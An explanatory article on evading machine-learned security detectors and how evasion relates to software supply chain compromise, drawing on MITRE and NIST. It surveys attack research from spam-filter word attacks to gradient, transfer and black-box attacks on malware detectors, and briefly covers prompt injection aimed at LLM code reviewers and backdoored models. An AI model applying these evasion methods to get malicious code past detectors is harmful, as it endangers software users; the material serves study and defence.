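# Evasion of AI-based security detectors and its relation to supply chain compromise

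## AI detectors, evasion and supply chain compromise defined

An AI-based security detector is a program that uses a machine-learned model to estimate how likely an input is to be malicious, and blocks the input or raises an alarm when the estimate is high enough. The input may be a file, an email, a web page or a piece of published code. Evasion means changing a malicious input so that a detector already in use lets it pass. Supply chain compromise is a separate kind of attack, in which the attacker reaches victims by tampering with software, data, models or tools that the victims get from others.

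Most software today contains components that outside developers wrote and published, and detectors scan these components at some points on their way to users. An attacker who hides malicious code in a component may have to evade a detector, but one who has stolen a publisher's password, or whose code reaches users before anyone scans it, may not need to. How much evasion contributes to supply chain attacks therefore has to be determined from evidence, which requires distinguishing between kinds of attack.

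### From input to decision

Engineers train a detector's model on examples labelled malicious or benign. Often a separate piece of software, the feature extractor, first reduces the input to a set of measurements, or features. *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE keeps up to date, describes one such product from the antivirus company Kaspersky. Software on the user's computer measures a program's header (the block of data that tells Windows how to load it), the file's sections, statistics about the data in those sections, and the strings of text inside the file. It then sends these measurements to a model on the company's servers, which classifies the file. Other detectors work more directly on text. Researchers who built a copy of an email filter from the security company Proofpoint used a "bag of words", which records the words in a message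 but ignores their order. A language model that reviews code takes in the code itself as text.

The detector outputs a score. The Proofpoint filter's scores generally ranged from 1 to 999, and a higher score meant a safer email. In many other detectors, a higher score means greater risk. A threshold determines whether the message is delivered, though some products leave a middle range of scores for people to judge. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes a commercial detector of phishing pages (web pages that imitate a real site to steal passwords). It combines several models and passes uncertain cases to human analysts.

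Three rates describe how well a detector performs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector scans 100,000 software packages, of which 100 are malicious.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious packages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign packages | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious inputs that the detector catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. Precision is low despite the low false positive rate because benign packages far outnumber malicious ones. If the false positive rate fell to 0.01%, there would be about ten false alarms and precision would rise to 90%.

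Precision thus depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the detector, so a figure measured on a test set with many malicious examples is a poor guide to precision where they are rare. Changing the threshold trades missed attacks against false alarms, since a stricter setting catches more malicious packages but also flags more benign ones, which analysts must then review. Vassilev and colleagues note that anomaly detection in security needs very low rates of both kinds of error, and that trying to achieve both makes models more susceptible to attack.

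Evasion moves malicious packages from the table's "alarm" column to its "no alarm" column and leaves the benign row unchanged. Recall on ordinary malware may therefore be a poor guide to recall on malware that somebody has altered. For example, in a test that MITRE includes in its catalogue, researchers at the network security company Palo Alto Networks trained a model to recognise the traffic malware uses to communicate with its operators, using about 33 million benign and 27 million malicious packet headers. The model had a recall of about 99% and a false positive rate of about 0.01%, and it identified headers from known malware with more than 99% confidence. The researchers then removed header fields that such traffic does not normally need, and adjusted the result until the model classed the packets as benign with more than 80% confidence.

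MITRE's account does not give the share of altered packets that got through, so the test shows that evasion was possible but not how often it would succeed. Another entry gives rates for a detector of the web addresses that botnets, or networks of hijacked computers, generate automatically. The detector recognised more than 70% of the addresses from 16 botnet families, but after researchers inserted a single string into each address, the rate fell below 25% for all 16.

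### What the attacker changes

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a model but not the model itself. An input altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies it is called an adversarial example. With images, attackers usually try to keep the alteration too small for a person to notice. A malicious program must still run after it is altered, so the attacker needs a functionality-preserving change, which alters how the program looks to a detector but not what it does. Vassilev and colleagues point to research in which methods borrowed from image recognition produced network traffic that could not exist in practice, so success against an image classifier does not by itself show that a malware detector is vulnerable.

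Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the model's answers or create adversarial examples against a substitute model and hope they also work on the target. An example that works on both is said to transfer. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods can succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

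Real attackers may not need any of these techniques. A research team identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that the commercial phishing detector had marked uncertain. The people behind them had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring an image. The count excludes pages that the detector had confidently passed, so it does not measure how common successful evasion was. MITRE notes that the altered logos in this case evaded the model that compares a page's appearance with known brands, but not the whole product, because other components identified the sites as phishing.

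Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, or alters the model directly, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen trigger. The attacker must plant the behaviour and later put the trigger into an input. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and test data, although an attacker can also plant a backdoor through the source code of the training software. Adding the trigger looks much like evasion, since a malicious input passes because of something the attacker added to it, but it exploits a weakness that was planted rather than one that arose from ordinary training.

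Prompt injection is the placing of text in data so that a language model reading the data treats the text as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues trace the problem to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel, and compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. If a language model reviews a file for malicious code, an attacker can write a message aimed at the model into the file, without changing the model or its training data. Prompt injection is then the means and evasion the intended result. MITRE lists them in that order in its record of one case, in which a malware author embedded such a message in a program. The message did not work on the language models that researchers tested.

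### How software reaches a user, and where detectors stand

Developers seldom write every part of a program themselves. They install packages, which are published units of reusable code, from a registry such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A package that other software needs to work is a dependency of that software, and it usually has dependencies of its own. A developer who installs one package may therefore get dozens, most of them chosen by people the developer doesn't know.

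A maintainer is a person whose account on the registry has permission to release new versions of a package. Many projects also use a build system, an automated service that turns source code into a finished package and often holds the credentials to publish it. Users get packages through an installer, a program that fetches them by name and version. Some package formats allow an install script, a small program that runs on the user's machine during installation, before the user opens the software.

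Attackers can enter at any of these places. In 2022 someone uploaded a package to PyPI under the same name as a dependency of a test version of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and the installer downloaded the PyPI copy instead. In another case, an intruder used an access token found in the build configuration of an Amazon coding assistant to add malicious code, which the next release automatically included. A name alone can be enough to get a package downloaded. When researchers uploaded an empty package to PyPI under a name that ChatGPT had made up, they counted more than 30,000 downloads. MITRE describes all three cases, and none of these steps required the attacker to alter code to confuse a model.

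Detectors may stand at several points along the path:

| Point on the path | What a detector there can examine |
|---|---|
| Maintainer's mailbox and computer | Emails, links, downloaded files, running programs |
| Source code repository | Proposed changes to the code |
| Build system | Incoming dependencies and the finished package |
| Registry | Each new version, before or after users can install it |
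| An organisation's download gateway | Packages that its staff request |
| User's computer and network | Install scripts, files and outgoing traffic |

A detector at one point in the supply chain protects only the stages after it. A scanner in the source repository cannot catch code that an intruder adds in the build system, and checks at the registry do not protect a maintainer from a phishing email. Detection can also come too late. If a scanner flags a package an hour after its release, everyone who installed the package during that hour has already run the code. The attack still counts as detected when the scanner's recall is measured, even though it succeeded against those users.

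### How MITRE and NIST classify the two attacks

MITRE divides its catalogue into techniques, which are attackers' actions, and tactics, which are the goals of those actions. Its *Evade AI Model* technique covers altered data that "prevents an AI model from correctly identifying the contents of the data", as well as deepfakes that pass as authentic. The definition explicitly includes evasion of AI-based malware detection. Its *AI Supply Chain Compromise* technique covers attackers who gain initial access by compromising "the unique portions of the AI supply chain", namely hardware, data and its annotations, AI software, or the model itself.

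In the July 2026 release, MITRE lists evasion under three goals: Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Impact. Someone who defeats a face recognition check to enter a tax system gains initial access, and malware that gets past a detector evades a defence. Impact covers cases where the error itself does the damage, such as a translation service producing wrong or offensive output. MITRE lists supply chain compromise only under Initial Access.

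The catalogue's *Evade AI Model* entry covers evasion of face recognition and translation models as well as security detectors. Its *AI Supply Chain Compromise* entry includes software packages common in AI systems, their dependencies and, since March 2026, tools for AI agents, but excludes malicious packages with no connection to AI. A count of the catalogue's cases in which the two attacks occur together would therefore miss much of the ordinary software supply chain.

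Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks mainly by whether they violate availability, integrity or privacy, with misuse as a fourth category for generative AI. They classify evasion as an integrity violation, in which the attacker makes a system produce predictions that suit the attacker. They cover supply chain attacks under a separate heading, where they discuss poisoned data and poisoned models. They leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

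Evasion describes what happens at a model, and supply chain compromise describes the route an attacker takes to get in, so a single operation can involve both. Neither MITRE nor Vassilev and colleagues state a general rule that one leads to the other. MITRE links each of the two techniques only to the goals it serves, and links one step to the next only in individual case studies. In their supply chain section, Vassilev and colleagues explain how a compromised model can cause errors later, but they do not present evasion as a way into the supply chain.

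### Three possible relations

The attacks could be connected in three ways:

- Evasion lets a malicious component through a check that stands between the attacker and the component's users.
- A compromised model or dataset makes later evasion possible, because the detector built from it contains a weakness that the attacker planted.
- Evasion on a developer's machine or mailbox yields the access that the attacker then uses to publish malicious code.

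The two classifications most clearly support a sequence in which compromise comes first and misclassification follows. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can offer pre-trained models with backdoors, and cite research in which such backdoors survived further training by the user. In two MITRE case studies, supply chain compromise comes before *Evade AI Model*. One concerns altered models inside Android apps. In the other, the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 exposed private stores of container images (ready-to-run bundles of software), and outsiders could write to about 70% of the stores. Both case studies describe what an attacker could do with a tampered model. The uses listed for the models in the exposed stores, such as face and object recognition, do not include malware detection.

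The closest case in MITRE to evasion that carries a malicious component past a check involves the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Attackers uploaded model files containing malware, and the site's scanner, Picklescan, failed to flag them because it could not read the files in full, though the malware still ran. However, Picklescan looks for known dangerous elements rather than using a learned model, and MITRE files the step under a different technique from *Evade AI Model*. On npm, the publisher of a malicious email tool avoided the extra scanning that new tools receive by releasing a harmless version first.

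Each of these cases shows only part of the path through a developer's mailbox. The phishing case involved evasion and possible password theft, but it ended with harm to the person deceived. In the Amazon case, an attacker used stolen access to make a malicious release, but the token came from a configuration mistake. Researchers who examined exposed Ray clusters (groups of computers that share AI workloads) also found Hugging Face tokens that could have let an intruder replace an organisation's models, but the clusters were open to anyone on the network.

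## Spam filters and the mathematics of evasion, 2004 to 2017

Early research on evasion concerned spam, where attackers were already active. By 2004 spammers were adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation, and engineers kept rebuilding their filters by hand in response. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described this contest as a game. The spammer gains when a message gets through but loses something with every change made to it. The filter's operator gains from correct decisions and loses from errors, and loses far more by blocking a legitimate email than by delivering spam.

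The filter in their game was naive Bayes, the usual choice at the time. It weights each word by how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate email, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. A spammer who knows the weights can calculate the easiest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer gained 20 units for each spam that got through and lost one for each word added, so it could add up to 20 words to a message. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. A second filter, which accounted for the chance that a message was a disguised version of other spam, missed 93 and blocked no legitimate email. When the spammer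 replaced words with synonyms, the second filter missed 164 spam messages and the ordinary filter missed 408.

However, the second filter had a large advantage because it was built with knowledge of the spammer's costs and strategy, while the spammer acted as if the filter had not changed. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides adapt in turn, their strategies never stabilized. Once innocent words had appeared in enough spam, they stopped helping messages get past the filter and the spammer dropped them, but a round later they worked again.

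### The cheapest change that passes

The spammer's task has a general form that also covers malware and malicious packages. Let x be the original input, described by its features, and x′ the altered one. Let f be the detector's score, t the threshold above which it blocks an input, and c(x, x′) the cost of turning x into x′. The attacker's problem is then:

Find x′ that minimises c(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < t.

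The penalty assigned to a change has to reflect what the attacker wants to keep. A spammer who deletes the product's name from an advertisement may get it delivered but won't sell the product. Similarly, a change that stops malware from running is useless to the attacker, even if it lowers the detector's score.

For a linear filter, such as naive Bayes, the smallest change has a simple formula. The score is a weighted sum, f(x) = w · x, where w is the list of weights. (Any constant term can go into the threshold.) Adding a change δ to the input gives

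f(x + δ) = f(x) + w · δ,

so the attacker needs w · δ to be at least as negative as the gap between score and threshold, f(x) − t. Suppose that cost is ordinary straight-line distance, written ||δ||. Of all changes of a given length, the one that points directly against w lowers the score most, by ||w|| × ||δ||, where ||w|| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Setting this equal to the gap gives

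||δ|| = (f(x) − t) / ||w||.

A change of this length brings the score exactly to the threshold, and a slightly longer one gets the input past the filter. A small change is therefore enough when the input scores just above the threshold, or when the filter's weights are large relative to the gap between the score and the threshold.

A simple example shows the idea and its limits. A filter has a threshold of 2.0, and a spam message contains two suspicious words with weights of 2.0 and 1.5. The spammer knows two innocent words with weights of −0.8 and −0.9.

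| Message | Score | Word changes | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Original | 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 0 | Blocked |
| With the first innocent word | 3.5 − 0.8 = 2.7 | 1 | Blocked |
| With both innocent words | 3.5 − 0.8 − 0.9 = 1.8 | 2 | Delivered |
| With the most suspicious word deleted instead | 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5 | 1 | Delivered |

Deleting a word takes fewer changes, but the spammer may need that word to sell the product. The distance formula gives a different result. For these four weights, ||w|| is about 2.77, so the smallest change has length 1.5 / 2.77, or about 0.54. This change would alter all four features at once and remove 39% of the first word, which is impossible because a message either contains a word or doesn't.

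The formula also depends on measuring cost as straight-line distance. If each feature instead has a fixed cost per unit of change, and features can vary continuously, the lowest-cost attack on a linear filter changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, used this fact in studying a spammer who does not know the weights.

### Learning from a filter's answers

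Dalvi and colleagues had assumed that the attacker knows the filter perfectly, which Lowd and Meek considered unrealistic. In their model, the spammer can learn about the filter only by sending test messages to an account behind it and seeing which ones arrive. The spammer tries to find a message that gets through and is nearly as close as possible to the one they wanted to send, without having to reconstruct the whole filter.

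The attack starts from one blocked message and one delivered message. The spammer changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter's decision flips. The last two versions differ by a single word and lie on opposite sides of the threshold. The spammer can then run small tests to learn how other words affect the decision. Lowd and Meek proved that with continuous features, an attacker can get arbitrarily close to the lowest cost with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

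Words are harder, because they are either present or absent. Even determining whether a given word can ever change the decision is NP-complete, meaning that no fast general solution is known. But the attacker doesn't need to know this about each word. Lowd and Meek's procedure starts from a message that passes the filter, undoes any unnecessary changes, and replaces two changes with one wherever the result still passes. If all changes count equally, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

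They tried the procedure on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, attacks on naive Bayes needed a median of 23 word changes and about 261,000 queries. The other filter used maximum entropy, or logistic regression, which is also linear but sets its weights to separate the two classes as well as possible. Attacks on it needed a median of 10 changes and 119,000 queries. Limiting the attacker to 1,000 common words reduced the queries to about 25,000 for naive Bayes and 10,000 for maximum entropy, with slightly more changes to each message. In 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy, the attack could not start because the spammer never found a pair of messages on either side of the threshold.

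Those queries disguised a single message, but a spammer who sends millions would rather have a list of words that works on most of them. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion paper by Lowd and Meek from the same year, estimated how many words such a list needs to get half of the blocked spam through.

| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
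|---|---:|---:|
| Common in ordinary text, rare in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First useful words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The figures in the top row come from whichever of four collections of English text worked best against each filter. Two cruder ways of choosing words failed. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers were already using them, and choosing common English words required more than 800 of them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) told security practitioners that random or common words had been ineffective against naive Bayes. This was true of those two methods, but choosing words by comparing ordinary text with spam was effective.

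When nobody attacked the filters, maximum entropy missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false positive rate. But it was easier to defeat by sending it test messages, because it gave some words very large negative weights. Both filters blocked 10% of legitimate email, which Lowd and Meek attributed partly to labelling errors. When they briefly tried a more lenient threshold that blocked 5%, the filters became more vulnerable.

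The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. When the best words were added to spam, naive Bayes blocked 87% less of it and maximum entropy blocked over 99% less. After retraining on a set that included altered spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. The remedy works only if operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words, and Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" this is true.

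### Following the gradient

In a linear filter a word always has the same effect on the score. In a non-linear model the effect of one change depends on the rest of the input, so a fixed list of good words may not exist. The attacker can still calculate the gradient, written ∇f(x), which lists how quickly the score rises as each feature increases from its present value. Moving a small step against the gradient lowers the score. The attacker then calculates the gradient at the new point and repeats:

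next x = x − s ∇f(x),

where s is the size of the step. If a step breaks a limit on what the attacker may change, the attacker moves the input back to the nearest permitted point.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, applied this method to detectors of malicious PDF files. They reversed the optimisation problem by fixing the largest permitted change and searching within that limit for the lowest score, because an input that only just passes can be caught if the defender moves the threshold slightly.

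The data consisted of 500 malicious and 500 benign PDFs, each represented by its counts of about 100 structural keywords. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt it, so the attacker could only add keywords. With the false positive rate at 0.5%, five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a model that places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples on either side. A non-linear version took somewhat more additions to evade.

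Neural networks at first seemed much more robust because their scores were almost flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped before making progress. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the input towards known benign files, many more attacks succeeded, which showed that the apparent robustness had come from a weakness in the attack. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a later review of attacks on PDF detectors, describes these as the first results to show that an attacker could evade non-linear malware detectors once they were in use.

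The attack produces a set of features, and the attacker must still build a file that has them. This is easy when the features are keyword counts and the attacker only needs to add keywords. Biggio and colleagues noted that other feature extractors are much harder to reverse.

### Why many tiny changes add up

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied the same problem in image recognition. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network assign it a chosen wrong label. They could only approximate the minimum, but for every image they tried, they found a change that worked and was hard to see. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while purposeful changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

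Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets scattered among normal inputs, too rare to turn up in a test set. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation that applies even to linear models. Suppose an attacker may change each of n features by at most ε. The best choice is to move every feature by the full ε in whichever direction helps. If the average size of a weight is m, the score shifts by

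ε × m × n.

The limit on each feature stays the same as n grows, but the total effect increases. If ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1 (both invented figures), the score moves by 0.1 with 100 features, too little to close the gap of 1.5 in the toy spam filter. With 10,000 features it moves by 10. Random changes mostly cancel out. If all the weights are the same size, changing 10,000 features by 0.01 in random directions typically moves the score by only about 0.1.

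Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave in nearly linear ways because engineers design them to be easy to train. An attacker can therefore treat the network as linear around one input and take a single step:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the model's error on input x with correct label y, θ stands for the model's parameters, and "sign" replaces each entry in the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, according to its sign. The step changes each feature by at most ε to raise the error. The equivalent step against a detector subtracts ε sign(∇f(x)) from a malicious input to lower its score.

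On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a step of 0.25 gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of its adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read digits altered this much, though the change is not invisible. Combining twelve networks helped little: the group misclassified 91.1% of examples designed against all twelve and 87.9% of those designed against just one. (Goodfellow and colleagues also tried adversarial training, an early form of a defence that others later developed.)

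The formula does not apply directly to spam or malware, because a spammer, for example, cannot add a fraction of a word to an email. Large numbers of features still help the attacker by offering more possible changes. The Hotmail filters had almost 290,000 features, which gave a spammer many words to choose from. The effort required depended on how many words the spammer had to add, rather than on how far each feature had to move.

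### Attacking a copy

All these gradient methods require the attacker to know the model, unless changes designed against a substitute model also work on the real one. Biggio and colleagues had already tried this with PDF files. Their attacker knew the features and the type of model but not the model itself, and trained a substitute on 100 files that the real detector had labelled. Attacks designed on the substitute succeeded only slightly less often than those designed with full knowledge of the detector.

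Szegedy and colleagues tested whether transfer depends on shared training data by training two networks of the same design on separate halves of a set of digits. The smallest changes that fooled the first network every time fooled the second only 5.9% of the time. When the researchers enlarged the changes by more than half, the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. An attacker who works on a substitute is therefore more likely to succeed by changing more than the minimum.

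Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to the direction in which an input is changed. If models trained for the same task learn similar weights, a change that raises one model's error should usually raise another's. In their test, when a neural network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an example, the two models chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When the network and a much less linear model were both wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant part of transfer but not all of it.

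The next advance removed the need for a training set. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the target to label data that they generated themselves. The method has five steps:

1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind and ask the target to label them.
2. Train a substitute model on the answers.
3. Use the substitute's gradients to create new inputs in the directions where its output changes most.
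4. Ask the target to label these, add them to the training data and train the substitute again, repeating as needed.
5. Create adversarial examples against the substitute and send them to the target.

"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" describes an attack on a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained models on data its customers uploaded. The attack trained a substitute model on the classifier's outputs and used it to produce adversarial examples. The classifier misclassified 84.24% of these examples when the substitute was built from 150 images in a standard test set. It misclassified 78.72% when the substitute was built from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, expanded to a training set of 6,400 labelled inputs. The second substitute recognised only 67% of ordinary digits correctly, so an inaccurate copy can still be useful if its decision boundaries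 are similar to the target's.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the attack to other kinds of model. Using 800 queries and a logistic regression substitute, they made a classifier on Amazon's service misclassify 96.19% of adversarial examples, and one on Google's service 88.94%. These percentages are weak evidence about security products, because the researchers had trained both classifiers themselves, on digits, using the companies' automated tools. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that the Google service was meant for a customer's own data and was separate from Google's ready-made image recogniser.

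Keeping a model secret therefore gives only limited protection, because an attacker can learn from its outputs, or from similar data without querying it, as the spammer with the list of 112 words did. Papernot and colleagues also found that the substitute attack got past defences that make gradients harder to use, because a defence on the target doesn't change the attacker's copy.

Secrecy can still make an attack harder. Papernot and colleagues knew what the target did and what form its inputs took, and they could submit any image they liked. An attacker may not know which features a malware detector measures, and a long series of strange queries may attract attention. Lowd and Meek argue that sending 100,000 test emails is reasonable to get 10 million messages delivered, but that even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. By the same reasoning, an attacker can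 easily test packages against a scanner that anyone can run privately, but if a registry scans packages only after publication, the attacker must expose a malicious package for each test.

### How later work changed the picture

Researchers have since revised their explanation of adversarial examples more than the finding that detectors are vulnerable to them. The linear account replaced the idea of scattered pockets, and in 2019 Ilyas and colleagues traced much of the problem to the data. In their account, models learn patterns that help predict the label but that small changes can reverse, and different models learn the same patterns because the patterns are in the data. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey of attacks on security systems, presents this as a likely explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between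 models of different designs, but still describes the reasons as unknown.

Transfer has proved less general than Papernot and colleagues suggested when they described it as strong across machine learning. Even their own results were uneven. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples they made for logistic regression, while misclassification rates for a deep neural network ranged from 0.82% to 38.27%. The attacks also changed their inputs by different amounts, so the rates are not strictly comparable. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites later experiments in which transfer was not universal, and concludes that nobody yet understands it well. A high rate between two digit classifiers is therefore weak evidence that an attack on one malware detector will work on another.

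In 2017 Liu and colleagues found that, on large image models, adversarial examples meant to cause any error transfer easily to other models, but those meant to cause one particular error rarely do. According to the 2020 survey, this distinction disappears when a detector has only two classes. This favours attackers of security detectors, because the only possible error on a malicious input is to label it benign, which is the error they want.

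## Attacks on machine-learning antivirus, 2017 to 2026

Windows programs are harder to alter without breaking them than spam or images. An email still works with a few extra words, as does an image with slightly different pixels. But a Windows program's first bytes identify the type of file, and its header records the position and size of each section, or block of content. Changing one of these values, or an instruction in the code, may stop the program from running.

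In another respect, malware gives attackers more freedom than images do. Changes to an image usually have to be too small to notice, but nobody looks at a program's bytes before opening it. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that a file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it still does its harm. The size of a change therefore matters less than whether the file still works after it.

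### From feature values to a working file

The inverse feature-mapping problem is the task of building a file with chosen feature values. It often has no exact solution. Many files can share the same feature values, and some combinations of values match no possible file. For example, a detector may measure a section's size and count how often each byte value occurs in it. If an attack raises the counts but not the size, no real section can match the result.

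Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, gave a general description of the problem. Let z be the original file and φ the feature extractor, so that φ(z) = x. The attacker wants to change the features by δ, but the altered file z′ usually has the features

φ(z′) = x + δ + η,

where η stands for side effects of making the change in a real program. Suppose, with invented figures, that a call to a common function would lower a file's score by 0.9, but that the code needed to make the call raises it by 0.4. The attacker gains only 0.5. In software, the attacker usually cannot calculate η in advance, and it may help or hurt.

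Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an attack on real files can exist only if the model misclassifies some permitted set of feature values. This condition is not sufficient, because the attacker may have no way to produce those values. It becomes sufficient if the attacker can set every feature to any permitted value, as with the pixels of an image. They also identified four constraints that any attack on real objects has to meet:

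- **Available transformations.** The attacker can make only certain changes automatically, and may be able to add code but not remove it.
- **Preserved semantics.** The altered program must still do what the attacker wants. No general method can prove that two programs behave identically, so the attacker has to test this.
- **Plausibility.** The result should look genuine to a person who inspects it.
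- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive ordinary clean-up, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Several earlier attacks did not meet these requirements. Grosse and colleagues had added entries to the file in which a malicious Android app declares its permissions and components, which let the malware evade neural-network detectors in 50% to 84% of cases. Pierazzi and colleagues objected that a defender could find and remove entries that the app never used.

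Their own attack inserted code from benign apps into malicious ones, along with everything that code needed to be valid. They targeted DREBIN, a linear model that classifies an app by which permissions, web addresses and other components it contains. The researchers trained it on part of a collection of about 170,000 apps and attacked the 5,330 malicious test apps that it detected. Every app they managed to alter evaded the model, and most took less than 100 seconds to alter. A hardened version, which spreads its weights more evenly, required changes to more features but also detected none of the altered apps.

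The 100% figure excludes apps on which the researchers' code-analysis software failed, and it assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the model. It is still strong evidence that a malware detector's robustness shouldn't be judged by the number of features an attacker must change. One piece of borrowed code can change many features at once, so the hardened model's extra protection made evasion only slightly harder.

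### Attacks on research detectors

Researchers have mostly attacked two kinds of detector for Windows programs. Both use static analysis, which examines a file without running it. One is MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. The other uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the results of many simple yes-or-no rules about properties such as the number of sections in a program and the functions it imports.

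An attacker can use gradients against MalConv, but not directly on a program's bytes. Each byte is a number from 0 to 255, but these numbers are only labels, so a slightly larger byte does not have a slightly different meaning. The network first converts each byte into eight learned numbers, which do have gradients. The attacker can then look for real bytes that move those numbers toward a benign classification, and place them where the program never uses them. Kolosnjaji and colleagues and Kreuk and colleagues published gradient attacks on neural malware detectors in 2018. Kaspersky reviewed this work in a study of its own models. It found that knowledge of the model made such attacks more effective, but noted that the researchers had not tested commercial products.

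Decision trees have no useful gradient, because their output jumps from one value to another. In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) tried reinforcement learning, which does not need the detector's gradient. In this method, a program called an agent tries actions and learns from rewards. Here the actions were changes to a malware file that were meant to keep it working, such as renaming a section or adding data at the end. The agent could make up to ten changes to each file. It never saw the detector's score and received a reward only if the detector then classified the file as benign.

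The researchers, most of whom worked for the antivirus company Endgame, trained separate agents on four sets of malware and tested each on 200 new files. They compared the agents with a program that chose its changes at random.

| Malware set | Evasion by trained agent | Evasion by random changes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mixed malware | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut (a virus family) | 10% | 9% |
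| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

With at most 200 files in each test, a difference of one to three percentage points is at most six files, which could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore more informative about the detector than about the agent, since random changes got up to a quarter of the malware past a model with a recall of about 90%. The evasion rates may also be too high, because the changes sometimes broke the program. When the researchers ran ten of the altered files that had evaded detection, two didn't work.

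Other researchers later achieved much higher evasion rates with reinforcement learning. *MERLIN* (2022) reports evasion rates of 100% against MalConv, 74.2% against a decision-tree model and 70% against a commercial antivirus product. A different learning method evaded the commercial product only 30% of the time, so one failed attack is poor evidence that a product is robust.

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, used a simpler method, similar to the spammers' method of adding good words. They copied data from benign programs into malicious ones, either at the end of the file or in new sections. The malware never executes this data, so its behaviour should not change, and the attacker does not need to run it after each attempt to check that it still works.

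The attacker starts with 75 blocks of benign data and decides how much of each to insert. If s lists the fractions used and x ⊕ s is the resulting file, the attack searches for the s that minimises

f(x ⊕ s) + λ C(s),

where f is the detector's score, C(s) is the number of bytes added, and λ determines how heavily the attacker penalises a larger file. A genetic algorithm does the searching: it tries a group of candidates, keeps the best, combines them, makes some random changes and repeats. The researchers attacked 500 malicious programs. The table shows the share that each detector still caught, with the average amount of added data in brackets.

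| Attack | Decision trees | MalConv |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 95% | 69% |
| Data at end of file, up to about 500 queries | 28% (941 KB) | 6% (927 KB) |
| Data in new sections, up to about 500 queries | 14% (1,227 KB) | 4% (935 KB) |
| New sections, with a heavy penalty on size | 57% (356 KB) | 39% (359 KB) |
| New sections, 30 queries, no score visible | 31% (1,080 KB) | 4% (880 KB) |

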